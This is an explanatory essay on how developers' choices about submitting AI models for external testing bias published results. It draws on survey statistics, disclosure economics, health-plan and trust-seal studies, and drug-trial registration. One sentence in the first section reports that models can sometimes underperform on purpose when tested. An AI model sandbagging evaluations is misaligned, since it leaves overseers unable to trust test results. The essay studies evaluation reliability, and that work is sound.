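# Selection effects when AI developers choose whether and what to submit for external evaluation

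## How choosing what gets tested changes what the tests show

External evaluation is the testing of an AI system by a body other than its developer, such as a government institute, a university, a non-profit group or a company that runs public rankings. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, sorts evaluation by its distance from the developer: a company's own staff do first-party evaluation, contractors do second-party evaluation, and evaluators independent of the company do third-party evaluation. External evaluation includes the second and third kinds. The case for it is that a company grading its own product has a conflict of interest, because it has reasons to grade it leniently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points to a growing literature holding that evidence about a model is credible only if outsiders can examine it independently of its developer.

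However, most external evaluation is voluntary. The same paper notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Developers therefore choose which systems reach testers, and these may differ from the systems that don't. A selection effect is a difference between the tested systems and all systems that arises because the tested ones were not chosen at random. Most of the tools for measuring selection effects come from pollsters and official statisticians, who have long faced the same problem because people can refuse to answer surveys.

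### The developer's three choices

A developer can choose not to submit a model for testing. In September 2026, Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the American company Anthropic had released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 without sending it to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time). Anthropic had not bypassed the institute before. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had made a second such decision.

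A developer that submits a model for external evaluation still chooses which version to submit, when, to which tester and with how much access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing body that became CAISSI in autumn 2026, often receives models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This helps testers look for dangerous abilities, because the model no longer refuses their requests. But the public never gets that version, and testing it does not test the safeguards on the released product. Developers can also choose versions to improve their standing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Meta's private testing of 27 variants on the ranking site Chatbot Arena before the company released Llama 4.

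When test results are not published, outsiders learn no more about a model than if it had not been tested. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the institute had evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023 and had so far shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. In May 2026, CAISI counted over 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the developers had still not released. There can be good security reasons for keeping such results private, and the developer is not always the one who does so.

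### Why a pass rate needs a list behind it

Suppose an institute announces that it tested 60 systems and that 54 of them, or 90%, passed. If the field contains 60 systems, the results cover all of them. If it contains 100, the institute has no results for 40, and if it contains 600, the 90% pass rate describes only a tenth of the field. The announcement is the same in all three cases. Readers can tell them apart only with a sampling frame, a list of every system that could have been tested.

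Official statisticians usually start from a list of everything they might sample, such as a register of addresses. Few such lists exist for AI. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) made one of the better attempts in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. They used language models to search for candidates, found 95, and screened them down to 30 for autonomy, prominence and public availability. They could document third-party testing for only three of the 30 (Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex) and found no information either way for 23. Some of those 23 may have been tested without anyone publishing the result, so a developer's decision not to publish can hide whether it submitted its agent for testing.

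Staufer and colleagues' frame excludes limited pre-releases and products that companies use only internally, and it includes only agents with a large public following or a prominent developer. Another list they consulted has more than 600 products. Survey researchers call such gaps undercoverage, which the University of Michigan's *Coverage error* defines as the absence of some units of the target population from the frame. Three in 30 is a fair figure for well-known public agents at the end of 2025, but it would be a poor one for all agents, and it does not cover internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it.

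Selection effects can occur even when nothing is wrong with the test, which makes them different from other faults in evaluation. A bad test measures the wrong thing, so its results would mislead even if every system took it. If a test's questions appeared in a model's training data, the model's score reflects memory as well as ability. A model may also behave differently when tested. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that UK AISI found models can sometimes underperform on purpose when a prompt tells them to.

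### The size and direction of the bias

Let each system *i* in the frame have a score $y_i$, which it would get if somebody tested it, and a probability $p_i$ of taking part. Write E[·] for an average over all systems in the frame. With N systems, the expected number of participants is N·E[p], and the expected sum of their scores is N·E[py]. Dividing the sum by the number gives the mean score that a tester can expect to see:

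$$\text{mean among participants} \approx \frac{E[py]}{E[p]}$$

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so E[py] equals E[p]·E[y] + Cov(p, y). Putting that into the fraction yields

$$\text{mean among participants} \approx E[y] + \frac{\text{Cov}(p, y)}{E[p]}$$

E[y] is the mean of the whole field, the thing one wants to know. The second term is the bias. Its numerator is positive if higher-scoring systems are likelier to take part, negative if they are likelier to stay away, and zero if taking part has no linear relation to the score. The denominator is the expected share of systems that take part, so the same covariance does more damage when few do. (The relation is approximate because a ratio of averages is not quite the average of a ratio, which matters when the participants number only a handful.)

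In *Working with Response Probabilities*, Bethlehem derives the bias in an equivalent form, as the correlation between the probability of taking part (p) and the score (y), times the standard deviation of each, divided by the mean of p. The formula applies both to a random sample in which some people refuse and to a web poll that anyone may join. The bias is zero if everyone is equally likely to take part, however low that likelihood is. Bethlehem also calculates the largest possible bias for a given participation rate. At 60% participation, it is about 0.8 standard deviations of the score. For a Dutch web survey completed by 170,000 of 12.8 million adults, it was 8.6 standard deviations.

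Actual bias is often far smaller than these limits. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies in which the nonresponse rate had very little correlation with the measured bias. In one comparison, a quick poll with a 25% response rate and a slower one with 50% gave statistically indistinguishable answers on 77 of 84 items. Low participation by AI developers is therefore a reason to ask who stayed out, but it is not by itself evidence that the results are skewed.

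There is some reason to expect stronger selection effects among AI developers than among survey respondents. Survey nonresponse is hardest to deal with when the value being measured affects the decision to take part. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) calls this non-ignorable nonresponse. People who ignore a questionnaire about diet have seldom worked out how their answers would look, but a developer can run much the same test in-house and decide about the external one knowing the likely result.

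In an example that fits the institute's announcement, 60 of 100 systems would pass a safety test and 40 would fail. Careful developers built the 60 that would pass, and each of these enters with probability 0.9, while each of the other 40 enters with probability 0.15. On average, 54 passing and six failing systems enter. Because careful developers are more likely to volunteer, the tester sees a 90% pass rate when the rate for the whole field is 60%. In the identity, E[p] is 0.6 and the covariance is 0.54 − 0.36 = 0.18, so the bias is 0.18/0.6 = 0.3, or 30 percentage points.

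Now suppose y measures a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Half the systems would score 80 and half 40, for a true mean of 60. If the developers of the high-scoring systems take part with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.3, the expected mean among participants is 70. The covariance is again positive, but a higher score now indicates more danger, so the field looks more dangerous than it is.

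Both patterns are plausible for current models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute* notes that the strength of safeguards still varies across companies, so test results depend on which companies volunteer. On capability, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A tester who saw only the newest closed models would therefore overestimate the capabilities of the field as a whole. Both patterns can also occur in the same round of testing. If the companies that volunteer have both the strongest safeguards and the strongest models, the results will make the field's safeguards look stronger, and its models more capable, than they are. The National Research Council stresses that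 this kind of bias is a property of a particular estimate, not of a survey in general.

The usual correction is reweighting, which counts each small firm more heavily if small firms are scarce among the participants. This works only if the participants in each group resemble the members of that group who did not take part. The National Research Council gives the example of surveys that overstate volunteering because people who do volunteer work are also more likely to respond. The standard adjustments cannot remove this bias because the difference persists within demographic groups. Weighting AI developers by size or country would leave the same kind of bias if the careful firms of each size and country were the ones that chose to participate.

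### What the volunteers' results leave open

In practice nobody knows the probabilities, and the tester has only the 60 volunteers and their 54 passes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out what follows from such data without any assumption about the missing cases, a line of analysis that he began in 1989. Split the field into those observed and those not:

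$$\text{pass rate of all} = 0.9 \times 0.6 + x \times 0.4$$

Here x is the pass rate that the 40 systems with no result would have had, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The pass rate for all 100 systems is therefore between 54%, if all 40 would have failed, and 94%, if all 40 would have passed. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the systems have no result.

Analysts more often report the single figure of 90%. That amounts to assuming that the data are missing at random, in other words that the absent systems would have passed at the same rate as the rest. Manski thinks this assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment. There are weaker ones, and each gives a different answer for the 100 systems:

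| Assumption about the 40 absent systems | Pass rate of all 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 54% to 94% |
| They would pass no more often than the volunteers | 54% to 90% |
| They would pass at the same rate | 90% |
| They would pass at least as often as the volunteers | 90% to 94% |

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used a one-sided assumption of this kind early in the pandemic. Doctors were then testing mainly people with symptoms or known contacts, so tested people were probably more likely to be infected than untested people. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of the population of Illinois had been tested, and without any assumption about the rest, the possible infection rates spanned more than 99 percentage points. Manski and Molinari assumed only that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested people, and put rough limits on the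 test's accuracy. This narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%, which is still very wide but rests on claims that few would dispute.

The usual complaint about the method is that its ranges are too wide. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, later judged its ranges too wide to be useful. Manski's answer is that stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible conclusions, and that researchers should accept a wide range when the data leave one. This seems right for AI testing, at least as a starting point. Anyone who quotes 90% for the whole field should give a reason to believe that the absent 40 resemble the volunteers.

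Retesting the volunteers does not narrow the range. An institute could test each of the 60 a thousand times and become certain that exactly 54 pass, but the pass rate for all 100 systems could still be anywhere from 54% to 94%, because the other 40 would remain untested. The range is also the same for a larger field in which 6,000 of 10,000 systems volunteer and 5,400 pass. For this reason, Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, treats the uncertainty from a finite sample separately from what would stay unknown even with unlimited data of the same kind. Results from the other 40 do narrow the range. If ten of them agree to a test and seven pass, it shrinks to between 61% and 91%. If the tester picks those ten at random, their results can also be used to estimate the pass rate of the remaining 30.

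A large number of volunteers can make matters worse by giving false confidence. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of Americans who had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine. A survey of Facebook users drew about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, came within about four points. In April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. People without a college degree were underrepresented in it and less often vaccinated, which contributes to the covariance term. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, objects that its measure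 of data quality does not separate selection from other survey errors, so the 17-point error may not all be due to who took part.

The surveys were no more reliable for the trend in vaccination than for its level, because their error was only a few points in January and grew as vaccination spread. Similarly, the pass rate among AI systems that developers volunteer for testing could rise because the systems improved or because developers stopped submitting weaker ones.

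A reader who counts every absent system as a failure will use the bottom of the range, 54%. If all buyers and regulators treat absence that way, any developer whose system would pass has a reason to submit it. In theory, developers should keep entering until only the worst systems are absent, which economists call unravelling.

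## Why silence does not expose a bad product: food labels, health plans and trust seals

The unravelling argument concerns sellers who know how good their products are and buyers who don't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published it in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, calls it the best-known theory of quality disclosure. If it held everywhere, compulsory testing would be unnecessary.

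Suppose five products have qualities from 1 to 5. Buyers know this range but not which product is which, and any seller can prove its quality for free. While all five sellers stay silent, buyers value each product at the average, 3. The sellers of products 4 and 5 can raise their products' valuations by disclosing, and the average of the silent products then falls to 2.

| Products still silent | What buyers think a silent product is worth | Who gains by disclosing |
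|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end, buyers know the quality of every product, even though the seller of the worst one never disclosed anything. This does not depend on competition. A single seller would face the same pressure, because buyers would keep lowering their estimate of its product's quality for as long as it stayed silent.

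The result depends on several conditions. Disclosure must be free, and buyers must be able to trust it. Every seller must have evidence about its product, and buyers must know that it does. Buyers must also notice when a seller is silent and draw the right conclusion. Dranove and Jin list other conditions, including that quality has a single dimension, that buyers will pay for any improvement in it, and that buyers know how quality varies across the market. They illustrate the last condition with cigarettes. No manufacturer wants to publicize the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand is less harmful than others, because the news would reduce demand for all cigarettes.

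### What costs and missing evidence do to the argument

Disclosure costs stop the unravelling before it reaches the worst products. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers pay exactly what they think a product is worth, and disclosure costs c. A seller of quality t earns t − c by disclosing. If everyone below t is silent, their products are worth t/2 on average, so the seller is indifferent when t − c = t/2, or t = 2c. A cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth of sellers silent, and a cost of 0.5 keeps everyone silent. Dranove and Jin credit the general result, that only sellers above some threshold disclose, to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982). Jovanovic also showed that if cost is the only reason for silence, compulsory disclosure is wasteful, because buyers already know that the silent products are the worse ones and the extra proof costs more than it is worth.

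Missing evidence is a bigger problem, because it means that some sellers of good products stay silent too. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarizes Dye's 1985 result that, if some sellers do not know their own quality, sellers of poor products can hide what they know and pass for uninformed.

To see how many would hide, keep the even range from 0 to 1, make disclosure free again, and let each seller hold evidence with probability one half, whatever its quality. A seller without evidence has to stay silent and cannot prove that it has none. A seller with evidence discloses if its quality is above a threshold t. Half of all sellers are then silent because they have no evidence, and their products average 0.5. A further t/2 of all sellers are silent because they are hiding a poor result, and theirs average t/2. The mean quality of silent products is therefore

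$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}+\frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{\frac{1}{2}+\frac{t}{2}}=\frac{1+t^2}{2(1+t)}$$

A seller exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so t must equal this mean. Multiplying out gives

$$t^2+2t-1=0$$

The positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Every seller that holds evidence of a quality below 0.41 hides it.

Buyers in this model correctly infer that silent products are worth 0.41 on average, and they pay that price. About 71% of sellers are silent, but only three in ten of those are hiding anything. Because buyers cannot tell a concealed bad product (worth 0.21 on average) from an untested one (0.5 on average), they overpay for the bad products and underpay for the untested ones. Averaging only the published results would give 0.71, while the true mean of all products is 0.5.

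Hiding declines only slowly as evidence becomes more common. If nine in ten sellers have evidence, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.24, so about a quarter of those with evidence still hide it. If 99 in 100 have it, the threshold is 0.09, so about 9% of those with evidence hide it.

### Salad dressing

In the United States, most food makers could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used label information and supermarket scanner data on salad dressings from before and after the change. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the higher-fat dressings did not. Mathios concluded that unravelling was an important force in this market, and makers of low-fat dressings behaved as the theory predicts.

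But the process stopped well before it reached the worst product. After labels became compulsory, sales of high-fat dressings fell by roughly 5%. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, the new labels could only have improved their opinion of it. The fall suggests that many shoppers had thought too well of the unlabelled dressings, although comparing sales before and after a law cannot fully separate the law's effect from a change in tastes.

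### Health plans that stopped publishing

Health maintenance organizations (HMOs) are American health insurers that mostly cover care only from doctors who have contracts with them. Patients find it hard to judge the quality of that care, so a non-profit, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), began to accredit HMOs in 1991. *Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) followed 901 HMOs through 1998. Applying was voluntary and cost $10,000 in fees plus $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. The NCQA published the outcome even if it refused accreditation. By the end of 1998, only 36% of HMOs had applied, but they were the larger ones and had 69% of all HMO patients.

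From 1996 the NCQA also invited every licensed HMO to publish, at no charge, standardized scores such as the share of eligible women who had been screened for breast cancer. About 30% took part each year. Both the low take-up and its pattern are hard to reconcile with the simple theory. Unravelling predicts that the number of competitors makes no difference, but Jin found that a plan was about 10% less likely to apply for accreditation for each additional competitor it faced. Counties with more HMOs were more likely to have at least one that disclosed and less likely to have all of them disclose. Jin's explanation is that plans used disclosure to set themselves apart. When some rivals have already published their quality, a plan may do better by staying silent and competing in other ways. As Jin points out, the finding is a correlation, and plans that disclose may simply prefer to enter markets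 with fewer rivals.

Jin's data show which plans disclosed, but not how good the silent plans were. *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2002) partly fills this gap by looking at plans that published scores one year and stopped the next. It uses the NCQA's own database, which lists more plans than the magazine tables Jin relied on. Of 329 plans that published in 1997, 161 (49%) withdrew in 1998, and of 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23%) withdrew in 1999. The odds of withdrawing were 3.6 times as high for plans in the bottom third for quality as for plans in the top third in 1998, and 5.7 times as high in 1999, after adjustment for plan type and data collection method.

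Quality differed widely. In the top third of the 1997 group, 74.7% of 13-year-olds had completed their immunizations, against 32.4% in the bottom third. Cost does not explain most of the withdrawals, because just over half of the plans that withdrew still collected their scores and sent them to the NCQA. They refused only publication, which until shortly before the study did not affect their eligibility for accreditation. McCormick and colleagues think that most of these plans feared, or already knew, that they would score badly again. But the researchers had no evidence of what executives were thinking, and some executives may have believed that poor record-keeping had made their scores too low.

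The NCQA had also noticed that plans that published their results did better than plans that didn't, and took this as a sign that its system was working. *Study questions whether competition among HMOs will inherently improve care quality*, a summary of research that Scanlon and colleagues published in 2005, reports the same gap in clinical scores and patient surveys. McCormick and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. The number of plans that published changed little from year to year, but which plans published changed a great deal, so the published average could rise while the average across all plans stayed the same or fell. Their reading is stronger, because a gap between plans that publish and plans that don't is what we would expect if bad plans were successfully hiding their results.

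### What people make of silence

Withholding information benefits a sender if the audience thinks too well of those who stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their decisions. The game removes most other explanations for incomplete disclosure, such as high costs or rivalry between sellers. It does not show to what extent professional buyers, who have more at stake, would make the same mistake.

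Sellers of good products may also stay silent. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced hygiene grades from A to D and let restaurants choose whether to post them online. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best explanation is partly countersignalling, in which a seller shows confidence in its reputation by not bothering to prove its quality. A diner who assumed that every restaurant without a posted grade had poor hygiene would have been wrong about some of the cleanest ones.

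### Trust seals

Websites that chose to buy a trust seal were less trustworthy than those without one. In the early years of online shopping, companies such as TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal to display to customers. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without seals among roughly half a million of the most visited websites. It measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems signed up at each site with a new email address, counted the resulting junk mail, and checked downloads for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

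A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. But Edelman's counts imply that about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Sites with sign-up forms and downloads could explain the gap, because they are more likely to seek a seal and also have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only such sites, and those with the TRUSTe seal still did worse.

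Edelman blames weak checking by TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, charged them up to $7,999 a year, and had revoked only two certifications in ten years. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants in more detail, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. That is too few cases to show that its members were better than average, but they did not appear worse in the full sample.

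In theory, buyers should learn to ignore a seal like TRUSTe's, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly, so reputable early members lend credibility to sites that join later. None of the 28 sites with a TRUSTe seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy. By January 2006, 3.4% of the 1,554 sites with the seal were, though Edelman had to judge earlier members by their later behaviour.

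TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This describes how TRUSTe screened applicants, but not whether the sites it certified behaved better than others. TRUSTe could fairly have objected that SiteAdvisor did not test compliance with TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week. The Federal Trade Commission (2015), a US consumer protection agency, later approved a final order settling its allegation that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised.

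The health plans and the seals had opposite selection effects. When a test can produce a bad score, as with the health plans, weak sellers have a reason to stay out, so the published results look too good. If almost anyone can pass, as with the seals, the sellers with the most to gain from passing may be the ones that customers would otherwise distrust.

### AI developers without a published result

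For AI, several of the conditions for unravelling fail at once. External evaluation burdens a developer even if the tester charges nothing, because it takes up engineers' time, may delay a release, and gives outsiders access to an unreleased model. The burden is greatest for small companies, so a developer that doesn't submit a model may be small rather than careless. The HMOs that skipped accreditation also tended to be smaller.

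Outsiders also rarely know who holds evidence. UK AISI has not published a list of the models it has tested, and Staufer and colleagues found no information either way for most of the agents in their index. This resembles Dye's model. A developer with a poor external result looks the same as one that never had a test, perhaps for an innocent reason, such as a tester with no staff to spare or a product that did not fit the test's format. For instance, buyers could not tell whether Amazon's face recognition software was weak just from its absence from the US government's tests.

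The argument also depends on buyers being willing to pay for what the test measures. A hospital buying diagnostic software wants it to be accurate, so it has good reason to ask for a score. But if a chatbot helps someone carry out a cyberattack, most of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. Customers may not pay more for a model that refuses such requests, and some would pay less. In that case, a developer loses few sales by staying silent about its safeguards, even if every customer assumes the worst.

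Publishing the names of tested models, without their scores, would remove one of these obstacles. In the worked example, buyers would know which half of the sellers held evidence. Unravelling would start again among those sellers, and buyers could no longer mistake the ones below 0.41 for untested sellers. A public list would therefore work almost like compulsory publication, and it could also discourage sellers from testing. Dranove and Jin cite models by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994) in which sellers that must disclose whatever they find choose to find out less. Their example is a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

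## Drug trials: what the published record left out and what compulsory registration changed

The drug market is unusual because outsiders can measure what voluntary disclosure leaves out. In most markets, only the sellers know which results they withheld. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report its trials to the federal regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. Doctors learn about the drug largely from medical journals, and for decades companies were free to choose which trials to write up. Researchers can therefore compare what the journals published with what the FDA received.

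### Antidepressants in the journals and at the FDA

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA records with journal publications for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, so the FDA's reviews of these applications provide a nearly complete list of the trials. The protocol (the written plan of the trial) must state in advance how the company will collect and analyse the data. The company later submits the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. Turner and colleagues used the reviews to identify 74 placebo-controlled trials of the drugs, with 12,564 patients. They then searched the journals for each trial, and when they found nothing, they asked the company whether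 it had published the results.

A trial counted as positive if the FDA judged that the drug beat the placebo on the primary outcome, the measure the protocol names as most important. Turner and colleagues classed 12 trials as questionable, including some that missed the primary outcome but showed a benefit on several secondary ones.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Unpublished |
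|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

Omitting trials and recasting results contributed about equally to this gap. If the journals had reported the same 51 trials as the FDA judged them, 37 (73%) would have been positive. Leaving out 23 trials raised the rate from 51% to 73%, and presenting 11 unsuccessful trials as successes raised it to 94%. For nine of those 11, the article did not mention the disappointing primary result, and for the other two, it gave that result less prominence than a more favourable finding.

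Even a cautious reader who knew that 23 of the 74 trials were missing, and calculated Manski's worst-case range, would have overestimated the share of positive trials. The range runs from 65% to 96%, but the true figure was 51%. The range was too high because the method takes the visible results at face value, and 11 of those were misleading.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. The journals overstated the effect of all 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%. By the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. So roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference came from missing trials, and the rest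 from how the articles reported the published trials. The drugs still beat the placebo in the full data, but by a smaller margin and less reliably than in the journals.

The unpublished trials were nearly as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153, so they were not simply the small trials. The comparison does not show whether companies sent only their successes to journals, editors rejected the failures, or both. It also covers only approved drugs, so it leaves out any antidepressant that a company abandoned before approval.

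Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with their unfavourable result intact, up from 11% for the older drugs. (The update counts four of 37 older trials here, where the 2008 paper counted three of 36.) Six were never published. The last two were published only in a joint article, which pooled them and handled patients who dropped out differently. Neither trial had a significant result on its own, but the article led with a significant one.

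The effect size for the newer drugs was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. The inflation had halved in absolute terms, from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05, but in relative terms it fell only from 32% to about 21%. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation disappeared. Those doses had done best in the trials, however, so there were fewer unfavorable results to leave out.

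The improvement also differed greatly between drugs. Each of the two drugs approved before 2013 had five trials that were not positive. Journals published none of the five for vilazodone and accurately reported two of the five for desvenlafaxine. The two drugs approved in 2013 had five such trials between them, and journals reported all five accurately.

Registration may be part of the reason. Turner and colleagues give a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 appeared in a journal in some form. The six trials that were never published are among the eight without a number. But many of the trials with a number probably also ran later, after lawsuits and critical studies had made concealment riskier. Turner and colleagues think the new registration rules played a major role, but accept that transparency might have improved substantially without them.

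### How registration became compulsory

The FDA already had a list of trials, but outsiders could make little use of it. For eight of the 12 older drugs, Turner's team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. A public registry makes such a list available to everyone. If a company has to enter a trial before it knows the result, it cannot later pretend the trial never took place. Readers can also check whether the outcome an article highlights is the one the company named at the start.

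The US National Institutes of Health opened such a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but registrations lagged at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it in advance. As the requirement took effect in 2005, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months, according to Turner and colleagues.

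The editors had no legal power, but they controlled access to journals that companies and academics wanted to publish in. Nobody knows at the start which trials will succeed, so a company has to register every trial it might later want to publish, including those that turn out badly. According to the University at Buffalo's *ClinicalTrials.gov Registration and Reporting Requirements Summary Table* (2024), researchers must register at or before the enrolment of the first patient, but they need not report results, and the only sanction is refusal to publish. Many journals that officially support the policy have not applied it strictly. Turner and colleagues note that they still publish a substantial number of trials that were registered late or never.

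Congress went further in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. It made registration a legal duty for many trials and required sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for them, to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov whether or not a journal ever published them. Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2016), in *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov*, explain why the act was not enough. Some of its key terms were ambiguous, so sponsors could not always tell whether the act covered a trial. It also required results only for products that the FDA had already approved for at least one use, so the trials of a drug that failed completely could stay out of sight. The Department of Health and Human Services addressed both problems in a detailed rule, in force from 2017:

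| Subject | Requirement since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Trials covered | Trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices with a link to the United States, except phase 1 drug trials (the earliest tests in people) and feasibility studies of devices |
| Registration | Within 21 days after the first participant enrols |
| Outcomes fixed at registration | The name of each measure, how the researchers will express it, and when they will take it |
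| Results | Within 12 months after the final data collection for the primary outcome |
| Permitted delay | Up to two more years while the sponsor seeks a first approval or approval for a new use; extensions for good cause |
| Documents due with the results | The full protocol and the plan for the statistical analysis |

The link to the United States can be a trial site there, a product made there for export, or an FDA authorization for the study.

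Fixing the outcomes matters because a trial usually measures many things. By the usual statistical standard, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any single outcome. If the researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes and choose the main one after seeing the data, the chance that at least one of them looks beneficial is

$$1-0.975^{20}\approx 0.40$$

Real outcomes overlap (a drug that lowers blood pressure may also prevent strokes), so the chance is usually smaller, but it is still well above 2.5%. Naming one primary outcome in advance brings it back down.

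Zarin and colleagues illustrate the detail the rule requires with a sponsor that might register blood pressure as the measure, change since the start of the trial as the way of expressing it, and three months as the time. If the sponsor then switched to the six-month reading, the change would leave a trace. But the sponsor can wait until it reports the results to say how it will summarize the data across patients, for instance by their average change or by the share whose blood pressure changed by more than a certain amount. The rule also allows more than one primary outcome, according to the definitions in the eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), the online text of the regulation. A registry entry doesn't prove that the sponsor registered in advance, either. According to the registry's *Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers can still add a study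 after it has ended, so a reader has to compare the dates.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for a change in trial results after registration began. They studied 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder, had supported since 1970. Each trial had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

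These trials give some indication of what fixing the outcomes in advance does, apart from the problem of unpublished trials, because the institute's large trials nearly always reach a journal. An earlier analysis put the share at 97%. If registration made a difference here, it probably did so by limiting what researchers could present as their main finding. Seven of the 30 earlier articles did not specify the primary outcome, whereas all of the later ones did.

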